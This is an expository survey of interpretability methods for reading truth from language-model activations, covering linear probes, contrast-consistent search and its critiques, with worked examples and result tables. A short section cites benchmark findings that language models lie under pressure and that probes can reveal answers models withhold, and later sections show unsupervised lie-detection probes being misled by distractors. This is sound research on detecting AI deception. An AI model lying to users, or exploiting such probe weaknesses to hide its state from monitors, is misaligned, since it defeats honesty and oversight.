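# Truth directions and concept neurons: well-known readings of neural networks and how they were revised

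## How a concept is read from a network's activations

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers design the arithmetic, but training on examples sets the numbers that govern it, called weights, and nobody specifies what any of them stands for. Interpretability research tries to work this out after training. One standard method is to look for a human concept at a definite place inside the network. This could be a single unit whose output rises whenever a face appears, or a pattern across many units that differs between true and false sentences. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace focused work of this kind on language networks back to 2016 and note that methodological objections followed quickly.

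Later tests changed how researchers understand several well-known findings of this sort. These include patterns inside language models that seemed to mark truth, lie detectors based on those patterns, and single units that seemed to represent an object, a sentiment or a stored fact.

### Activations, neurons and directions

For each input, every unit of a network outputs a number called its activation. The units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer, in a fixed order, form a vector. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own vector at every layer. Models that generate text pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "The earth is round" the vector at "The" cannot contain information from the word "round". For that reason, researchers usually use the vector at the end of the sentence.

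Suppose a layer had only three neurons, and that "Paris is in France" produced the vector (4, 1, 1) while "Paris is in Italy" produced (1, 4, 0). A direction is a list of weights, one for each neuron, and an input's score along it is the weighted sum. With the weights (2, −1, 2) the scores are

2×4 − 1×1 + 2×1 = 9 for the true sentence, and

2×1 − 1×4 + 2×0 = −2 for the false one.

If true sentences in general scored high along this direction and false ones scored low, it would be a candidate truth direction. A single neuron is a special case of a direction, because the weights (0, 0, 1) return the third neuron's activation.

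Whether to look for a concept in single neurons or in directions depends partly on the part of the network. In some layers, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that individual coordinates in these layers matter to the computation and are natural candidates for concepts. Elsewhere, notably in the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its results, no coordinate is special, and a concept may lie along any direction. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The idea that concepts lie along straight directions is itself a hypothesis, which the survey treats as an approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

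### Training and testing a probe

Researchers usually set the weights of a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a layer's activations as input while the network stays fixed. The usual probe is linear. It computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, w is the direction and b is a constant, and then converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. With b = 0 and the standard logistic function, the two Paris sentences would score above 0.99 and about 0.12.

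To train a truth probe with labels, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs each through the network and stores the resulting vectors. A program then adjusts w and b in small steps so that the probe's output moves towards 1 for the true statements and towards 0 for the false ones. A cruder method subtracts the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the difference as the direction. Training without labels needs a substitute for the answers, usually a pattern that scores for the concept should show. Contrast-consistent search, for example, trains the probe to give opposite, confident scores when the same question is paired with each of two opposite answers. The probe receives only the vectors, not the text, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare its task to inferring from a brain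 scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are considering.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples is weak evidence that the layer represents the concept. Real layers have thousands of coordinates, and when a layer has more coordinates than there are examples, some direction will separate the examples under almost any labelling, even a random one. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

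Testing a probe on fresh examples helps, but examples from the same source can share a flaw with the training set. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives a standard example from image recognition, in which a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to tell grass from sand. It will then pass every test on similar photographs but label a cow on sand as a camel. Researchers therefore emphasise generalisation, which is how well a probe works on inputs unlike those in its training set. Generalisation is harder than usual for truth probes because they are meant to judge statements that people cannot yet label, but their training sets can contain only statements whose truth nobody disputes. This rules out statements such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices".

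These tests often report accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of cases a probe gets right, and it depends on where one sets the threshold between "true" and "false". AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If two true sentences score 9 and 3, and two false ones score 5 and −2, then three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order, which takes as much information as getting them all right. Reversing the sign of the direction then gives an AUROC of 1.

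Detectors of rare things need two more measures. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of all the cases the detector should find that it does flag. Suppose 100 of 10,000 statements are lies, and a detector catches 90 of the lies but also flags one honest statement in ten. Its recall is 90 per cent, but its precision is about 8 per cent, because it flags 990 honest statements along with the 90 lies. A neuron can have the opposite fault, responding only to faces but missing most of them.

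### Present, used, or something else

"The network has a direction for truth" can mean several things, which call for different evidence. The weakest is that information about truth is present in the activations. One variable carries information about another when knowing the one reduces uncertainty about the other, as smoke does for fire in the example of Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*. A working probe is good evidence of presence, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the reason in terms of information theory. The information that activations h hold about a property Z is

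I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

the uncertainty about Z beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot fall below the uncertainty that remains. With equal numbers of true and false statements, H(Z) is one bit, so a probe with an expected error of 0.3 bits shows that the activations hold at least 0.7 bits about the labels. A failed probe shows much less, since the information may be there in a form too intricate for that probe.

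Presence does not settle whether the network uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this disconnect between the probe and the original model among the main limitations of the whole approach: activations can carry leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer draws on. To test for use, researchers intervene, most often by ablation. They remove or zero a part of the network and see what changes in the output. Ablating the third neuron of the toy layer turns (4, 1, 1) into (4, 1, 0). Ablating a direction means subtracting the part of the vector that lies along it:

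h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For the true Paris sentence, this gives (4, 1, 1) − (9/9)(2, −1, 2) = (2, 2, −1), which has a score of zero along w.

An ablation can mislead whether or not the output changes. If the output stays the same, the network may still use the information, because a redundant copy or another pathway can compensate for the loss, as Barez and colleagues warn. If the output changes, the ablation may have damaged something else. In an example Harding discusses, a model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" for the gap in "The man with the children … at us". If erasing grammatical number from the activations removes this preference, the model may have used number, or the erasure may have also damaged information about the sentence's structure, which is stored in the same vector. Harding therefore requires that an ablation leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly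 unchanged.

A probe may still have found some other property that went along with the concept in the training data. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this with probes trained to detect a concept in a representation that did not contain it. When the concept was uncorrelated with the network's main task, the probes got about 50 per cent right, no better than chance. Their accuracy rose as the correlation increased, because they picked up the feature for the main task instead. Probes for truth are open to the same error. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that, on any set of statements people can label with confidence, being true will nearly coincide with being true and commonly believed, with being true and easy to verify online, and with being accepted by the scientific community.

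How much evidence a reading needs depends on its purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with interventions. Barez and colleagues accept weaker evidence for monitoring, where detecting a dangerous state matters more than knowing the mechanism behind it. That is a fair defence of a probe whose direction the network may not use. It does not justify relying on a probe that tracks something usually found alongside the dangerous state, because the probe will fail when one occurs without the other.

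### Harding's conditions and the uncle who is always wrong

Harding brings these concerns together in three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

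The condition about misrepresentation helps explain a model's failures. Suppose BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher can shift the activations until the part-of-speech probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more grammatical, the result supports the explanation.

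Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition, and other philosophers have proposed different ones. For truth, Herrmann and Levinstein consider the misrepresentation clause redundant, because anything that can tag sentences as true can also tag a false one as true. They also require the reading to be coherent, so that a reworded sentence gets the same verdict and its negation the opposite one, and uniform, so that the same decoding method works for sentences about cities and sentences about numbers. Yetman requires that a representation support robust behaviour, but not that the behaviour succeed. A traveller who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map still represents the city. These conditions don't fully separate a concept from the properties that accompany it. If two properties are so correlated that no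 intervention can change one without the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

Levinstein and Herrmann use a story to show how an accurate probe can still fail to reflect the network's own state. A forecaster earns more for more accurate predictions of share prices. The forecaster's only source of information is an uncle who is always wrong about whether a price will rise or fall, so the forecaster inverts his predictions and does very well. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his opinions, and he keeps buying shares according to what he believes. In Harding's terms, the forecasts satisfy information but violate use. A probe trained on labels is like the forecaster. Training pushes it towards whatever transformation of the activations matches the labels, without checking how the network uses those activations.

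### Why researchers wanted to read truth

Researchers began looking for truth in activations because language models can output statements that they do not internally treat as true, so their answers are poor evidence of what they do treat as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models about the same fact neutrally and under pressure to misstate it. They counted a lie when a model's neutral answers were consistent and its answer under pressure contradicted them. Among ten leading models of the time, the share of lies ran from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across a wider set, models trained with more computation gave more accurate neutral answers but were, if anything, less honest. MASK compares only outputs, whereas Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, also examined activations, using three openly available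 models and about 1,700 factual questions. They measured how often each model's output probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one, and how often a linear probe on its activations did. The probe did better on all three models, by a relative average of 40 per cent, with gaps ranging from 14 to 57 per cent. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. A reliable way of reading such information could expose a model's lies, including those its users cannot check.

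## Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on a model's activations without using labels or the model's own answers. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

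Burns and colleagues worried that the way developers train language models can lead the models to output false statements. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce falsehoods the raters cannot detect. Both faults come from the training objective, so the researchers did not expect larger models to be free of them.

### Contrast pairs and the subtraction of averages

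The method starts from a set of questions, each with two mutually exclusive answers. The researcher writes out each question twice, once with each answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts form a contrast pair, in which one is true and the other false, but the probe is trained without labels showing which is which. Film reviews can also form contrast pairs, with "positive" or "negative" added at the end, as can news articles, with either the real topic or a random wrong one. The network processes each text separately, and the researcher stores the vector at the last token.

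The two texts in a pair differ in two obvious ways: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference from the vectors, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector, then does the same for the "No" vectors.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first outputs 10 after "Yes" and 2 after "No". The second outputs 3 for a true text and 1 for a false one.

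| Text | Activations | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (10, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (2, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | (10, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No | (2, 3) | (0, 1) |

The "Yes" average is (10, 2) and the "No" average is (2, 2). Subtracting each group's average from its texts sets the first neuron to 0 and the second to 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones.

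This works because the right answer is "Yes" to one question and "No" to the other. If every right answer were "Yes", the averages would be (10, 3) and (2, 1), and the subtraction would turn all the vectors into (0, 0), removing the information about truth along with the information about the word. Burns and colleagues balanced the right answers in their datasets, which takes some knowledge of what the answers are. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) showed that CCS can fail without that balance. In practice, datasets will often be imbalanced. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of searching for malicious code, where most of the available examples will be harmless, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They tried CCS and several other methods on imbalanced training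 sets and found that none performed reliably.

### The two losses

CCS uses the usual linear probe, applied to each vector x after the subtraction:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b),

where θ is the direction, b the constant and σ the logistic function. Write p⁺ for the score of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the score of the "No" text. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

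consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a score of 0.5, which would be useless. The confidence loss penalises this because it is small only when at least one of the two scores is close to 0. Both losses are needed, since a probe could minimise the confidence loss alone by giving every text a score of 0.

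| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The third and fourth rows show a small flaw. Scoring both answers as true gives a higher loss than scoring both as false, although the two mistakes are equally illogical. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) corrected this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* with a symmetric confidence loss, which also counts how close a score is to 1.

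In practice the two scores rarely add up to exactly 1, so CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For scores of 0.9 and 0.2, this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, and the prediction is "Yes". Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest loss, which can be computed without labels.

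### Which end means "true"

The first and last rows of the table have the same loss but opposite predictions, 0.85 and 0.15. A probe that gives high scores to true texts can therefore fit the training objective as well as one that gives high scores to false texts. CCS sorts answers into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group contains the true answers.

Burns and colleagues tried both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to a probe's two outputs on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. A probe that got 30 per cent of the answers right would therefore count as 70 per cent accurate, and no probe could score below 50. This choice takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it raises the average score of coin flips on 400 questions from 50 to about 52 per cent. A random direction can score higher, because it may happen to correlate with truth, positively or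 negatively, and either correlation raises the score. A fair comparison therefore includes probes with random weights, which Farquhar and colleagues later used.

Burns and colleagues also described a way to tell which group is the true one without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false. The group the probe assigns it to is therefore the false one. They left this as a proposal, but Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions in this way to make the method fully unsupervised. Using labels for this step has remained common, and Canavan and colleagues still used test labels to orient their unsupervised probes in 2026.

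### Results on six models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting articles by topic, choosing the more likely ending of a story and answering yes-no questions about a passage. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60 per cent and tested on the rest. They used an average of nine differently worded prompts per dataset.

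"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with two other methods of getting answers. The first, zero-shot answering, gives the model a question without worked examples and takes whichever answer the model rates as more probable. Models often favour one answer word regardless of the question, so a calibrated version moves the threshold until the predictions are split evenly between the two answers. Calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 per cent. The second method was a probe trained with labels, which served as an upper bound for CCS.

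| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Probe with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The averages exclude the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Its zero-shot answers were 90.5 per cent accurate, compared with 77.6 per cent for CCS.

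The average gain of four points was uneven across models. T5 contributed more than 60 per cent of it, and without T5 the gain would be just under two points. On RoBERTa, CCS did worse than the model's own answers. Its lower sensitivity to prompt wording was a steadier advantage. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, about half the 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers.

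GPT-J was the only autoregressive model in the test, meaning that it processes text strictly from left to right, as most later chat models do. CCS reached 61.7 per cent on it. The probe with labels reached 78.1 per cent on the same activations, so the activations contained a good deal of information about the answers that CCS had missed. Bashkansky et al. investigated this weakness and improved the results on autoregressive models.

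The type of model only partly explains the results of CCS, which also vary by dataset. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, applied CCS to Llama-2-7b, which is also autoregressive, starting each probe from 30 random points. At the answer token, average accuracy was 99 or 100 per cent on simple statements about numbers, cities and Spanish translations, and 87 and 93 per cent on two sets of reviews. But it was only 54 per cent on a dataset about whether one text implies another and 59 per cent on one about causes and effects, both close to guessing.

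### The misleading prefix

To be useful for finding knowledge that doesn't show in the model's answers, the probe should stay accurate when those answers get worse. Burns and colleagues tested this by placing a list of questions with absurd answers before each prompt. In these answers, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and telescopes worked by beams that come out of the eye. A model that imitates its context should then answer the real question wrongly too.

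The prefix made little difference for most of the models. But for UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, it lowered calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a probe can stay accurate when a model's output becomes less accurate.

This result is weaker evidence that UnifiedQA "knew" the right answers and gave wrong ones because it was imitating the prefix. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with *correct* answers had much the same effect, and they acknowledge that accuracy may have dropped only because the prompt was unusual. On film reviews, they found that the prefix with wrong answers shifted probability away from "positive" and "negative" and towards irrelevant words, including numbers like those in the prefix. They read this as some sign of imitation, though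 it looks more like distraction than a switch to the opposite answer.

The result also depended on the probe's location. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The stable figures come from the encoder. The accuracy of a CCS probe on the decoder fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, nearly as much as that of the zero-shot answers.

### The argument that the direction is truth

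Burns and colleagues' main reason for interpreting the direction as truth is that truth has a logical structure few other features of a text share.

The method rules out several features that a probe might track instead of truth. A question's topic, length and style are the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so a probe that tracked one of them would give both halves nearly the same score, and its loss would be high. The final word differs between the halves, but in the same way in every pair, so subtracting the averages removes it. Any feature that remains after both steps must switch between the two halves, one way for some questions and the other way for others. Truth must do this, and it is not obvious what else would. Because the training uses neither human labels nor the model's answers, it doesn't push the probe towards human errors or towards what the model would have said.

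Three further findings supported this reading. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained separately on each one, although the test still involved subtracting each new dataset's own averages. CCS could also work with very little data, sometimes a single contrast pair. Finally, it did well in a case where the model's output was much less accurate. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, gave it Amazon reviews with no words missing, and put the label in the middle of the text instead of at the end. CCS was 93.7 per cent accurate, compared with 71.6 per cent for answers based on the model's output.

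The paper's conclusions vary in strength. In the abstract, Burns and colleagues describe their results as a first step towards "discovering what language models know, distinct from what they say". In one heading, they state that CCS finds a representation of truth that does not depend on the task, but in the text below it they write only that models may have such a representation and that CCS may approximately find it. They also note that the method needs a model that actively evaluates whether its input is true, and that they had not tested it on models that lie.

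Many readers remembered the stronger version of the claim. Farquhar and colleagues summarise the key claims as saying that knowledge has a consistency structure that few other features share, and that the probe therefore elicits knowledge. They reject this because they prove that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss equally well, and because probes in their experiments detected distracting features they had deliberately added instead of knowledge.

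The accuracy figures could not show whether the method had found what the model treats as true, because they measure agreement with the correct answers. If a model had learned a common misconception, a method that read its knowledge perfectly would reproduce the misconception and be marked wrong.

### The top principal component

The consistency loss is the part of CCS that expresses the logic of truth, so it matters how much of the method's accuracy depends on this loss. Burns and colleagues had also tried a variant without it. The variant subtracts the "No" vector of each pair from the "Yes" vector and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. It then splits the pairs into two groups by whether they score above or below zero along that direction. In the two-neuron example, the difference is (0, 2) for the question about cats and (0,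 −2) for the sum. These differences vary only along the second neuron, which is the one that separates true from false.

This variant averaged 70.1 per cent, against 71.2 for CCS, but it did better than CCS on RoBERTa, 65.7 per cent to 62.1. Another variant, which looks for a direction that divides the differences into two tight clusters, averaged 70.2 per cent. Burns and colleagues took these results as a sign that truth is a salient feature of the activations and therefore easy to find.

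In 2023 Scott Emmons pointed out that the principal-component variant is roughly 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS, which suggests that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning, and that the consistency loss may not matter very much. Farquhar and colleagues cite this observation and report that their own experiments largely agree with it.

The variant does not abandon the idea of consistency altogether, though. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two halves of a pair along some direction, after the subtraction of averages. The variance that the method maximises is

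mean of (s⁺ − s⁻)² = mean of (s⁺)² + mean of (s⁻)² − 2 × mean of (s⁺ × s⁻).

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A defender of CCS can therefore reply that the simpler method contains the same two requirements in another form. But this reply also weakens the case for CCS, because the top principal component is by definition whatever varies most between the two answers, and nothing in the formula is specific to truth.

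Schouten and Bloem tested the two losses by training probes with one of them removed, on five datasets where full CCS scored between 87 and 100 per cent. With only the confidence loss, average accuracy was between 81 and 100 per cent. With only the consistency loss, it fell to between 60 and 70 per cent. The confidence loss is meant to prevent the solution in which every score is 0.5, but preventing that solution by other means did not restore the accuracy. They argue that if activations hardly vary along a direction, every text scores close to 0.5 and the pairs are trivially consistent. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions with high variance, close to the top principal components.

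They also found a limit to Emmons's point. At the answer token, the top component matched CCS almost exactly on these five datasets. At the full stop after the answer, it failed on three of them:

| Accuracy at the full stop (%) | Number comparisons | Cities | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top principal component | 56 | 51 | 53 |
| CCS (median of 30 runs) | 92 | 98 | 93 |

The information was still there, but in the second or fourth component instead of the first. CCS found it, and so did Schouten and Bloem's own method, which looks for directions along which the sum of a pair's two halves is small relative to how much the activations vary. So consistency does help when truth is not the largest difference between the two answers.

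Burns later worked on *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the aim of CCS but doesn't use a probe. Its algorithm uses a model's output probabilities to search for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The results were competitive with training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness.

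## Why consistency under negation does not single out truth

Farquhar and colleagues at Google rejected the claim that contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds what a model knows. They based this on two theorems about the CCS loss and a series of experiments in which CCS often found something else.

### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing a digit. Let h be 1 for a question that has the property and 0 for one that lacks it. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" text of each pair the score h and the "No" text the score 1 − h. Its losses are

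consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)² = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. Both losses are squares, so no probe can do better. The probe's prediction for each question is

½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] = ½ [h + h] = h,

so it answers "Yes" to every question that has the property and "No" to the rest.

| Question | Right answer | Score with "Yes" | Score with "No" | Probe's answer |
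|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 1 | No |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 7 a prime number? | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 0 | 1 | No |

This digit probe gets two of the four questions right, no better than guessing, but its loss is zero, the same as a perfect truth probe's.

Real probes never reach a loss of exactly zero, and the second theorem covers them. Start with any probe and any list of yes-or-no answers to the questions. Where the probe's prediction agrees with the list, leave its two scores alone. Where it disagrees, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The prediction then becomes

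½ [(1 − p⁺) + p⁻] = 1 − ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)],

which turns a "Yes" into a "No" and the reverse, so the new probe gives exactly the answers on the list.

Replacing each score p with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged. The consistency loss is the square of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, and the replacement only flips the sign of that quantity. Farquhar and colleagues' symmetric confidence loss is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the replacement only reorders these four numbers. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Both losses stay at 0.01, but the prediction moves from 0.85 to 0.15.

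A low CCS loss is therefore not in itself evidence that a probe has found truth. But Farquhar and colleagues concede that the theorems only prove that these other probes exist. Training may never find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express them. This is a large concession, because the theorems let a probe be any function of the question, while Burns and colleagues made their claim about the features a language model actually represents. If any function is allowed, even a probe trained with labels could give arbitrary answers outside its training set. Which feature a probe finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, so researchers have to check by experiment whether it is truth.

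### What a linear probe needs in order to learn a distractor

Suppose a researcher adds the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Both members of each contrast pair contain the same word, so a probe that just detected "Banana" would have a high consistency loss. It is therefore not obvious how CCS could learn to tell the two words apart.

The more complicated probe in the first theorem gives a high score to a text that has "Banana" and the answer "positive", or "Shed" and the answer "negative", and a low score to the other two combinations. This is an exclusive-or, meaning that the result depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. The probe's scores do switch between the halves of a pair, in opposite directions for "Banana" and "Shed" prompts.

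A linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or from the two words alone. Let the first neuron of a layer be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and the second be 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) should then score above zero, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) below. But whatever the weights are, they cancel when one adds the scores of the first two vectors, which leaves twice the constant b. The same happens with the other two vectors. So 2b would have to be both above and below zero. The probe can succeed only if the network has already computed the combination and stored it along a direction of its own, like the third neuron here:

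| Last word | Answer | Activations | After subtraction of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Banana | negative | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Shed | positive | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) |
| Shed | negative | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |

CCS subtracts the average "positive" vector, (0, 1, 0), from the "positive" texts and the average "negative" vector, (0, −1, 0), from the "negative" ones. This removes the answer from the second neuron but does not change the third. The difference between the halves of a pair is now (0, 0, 2) for "Banana" and (0, 0, −2) for "Shed", so both CCS and the top principal component separate "Banana" pairs from "Shed" pairs.

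More subtraction of the same kind would not solve the problem, because truth on contrast pairs is also an exclusive-or, here of the review's sentiment and the appended answer. The completed text is true if the answer matches the sentiment. A procedure that removed every combination with the appended answer would therefore remove truth too.

Whether language models store such combinations is an empirical question. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain the distractors in the same way and cite an investigation in which Sam Marks found exclusive-or directions for arbitrary pairs of features. A network could benefit from these directions because a linear readout can compute any yes-or-no function of two conditions if the two conditions and their exclusive-or each have a direction.

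A reasonable objection is that combined features don't usually mislead ordinary probes. If a probe is trained to detect "Banana" using only texts that end in "positive", the plain feature and the combined one are identical on those texts, so the probe might learn a mixture of the two and then fail on texts that end in "negative". A possible reply is that the plain feature is usually much more prominent, so ordinary training settles on it. CCS can't use the plain feature, because it is the same in both halves of a pair, so the weaker combination remains a candidate.

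### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model that processes text from left to right. The data were film reviews, yes-no questions about a passage, and short texts to sort by topic. Each experiment compared an ordinary prompt with an altered one. The team trained every CCS probe from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, not just those of the probe with the lowest loss. A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the right answers could still be read from the activations.

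In the first experiment, the team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random after the answer. The unsupervised methods classified the sentiment of film reviews well with ordinary prompts on Chinchilla, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent with the added words. The top principal component and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters, separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. CCS's results varied with the starting point, but a substantial number of its probes separated the two words with 100 per cent accuracy.

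The effect was weaker in other cases. On topic sorting with Chinchilla, the right answer was still the largest difference between the halves, followed by the random word, so the principal component still did well. The instruction-trained T5 was also less affected, although some CCS probes still learned the random words.

The second experiment replaced "Banana" with a more natural distractor, since nobody would add that word to a real dataset. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the team added a statement, chosen at random, that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result on Chinchilla and T5-11B. The instruction-trained T5 needed several mentions,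 and the team repeated her opinion five times in the main test.

The experiment shows that CCS missed the sentiment of the review, but it is much weaker evidence that the probe found a representation of anyone's opinion. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" in two places, once as Alice's opinion and once as the appended answer. Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probe may only track whether these two words match, which is exactly their exclusive-or. They note that this explanation is simpler than the idea that CCS read a character's belief instead of the model's own, and fits equally well.

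A third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. In three worked examples, Alice sorted texts by topic and answered correctly unless the topic was a company. The prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist and would avoid the word "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on the other topics. The principal component and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

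This result is fragile. The instruction-trained T5 gave high accuracy with both prompts, and the probes on T5-11B mostly learned whether a text was about a company at all. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in three other models. It is also debatable whether the probes that followed Alice were wrong. Each text ends with a report of what Alice says, and the prompt states that she will not say "company". A probe that predicts her answer may be classifying that report correctly.

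### Prompt wording and agreement between methods

Farquhar and colleagues planted no feature in the fourth experiment. They compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. The default prompt asked only whether an answer was true or false. The second told the model to take each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were less accurate with the default prompt than with the other two. On the two T5 models, the differences were less systematic, and most results on T5-11B were at chance.

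Laurito and colleagues found a similar pattern with Mistral-7B, using a different set of claims that people often get wrong.

| Accuracy | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with labels | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Top principal component | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
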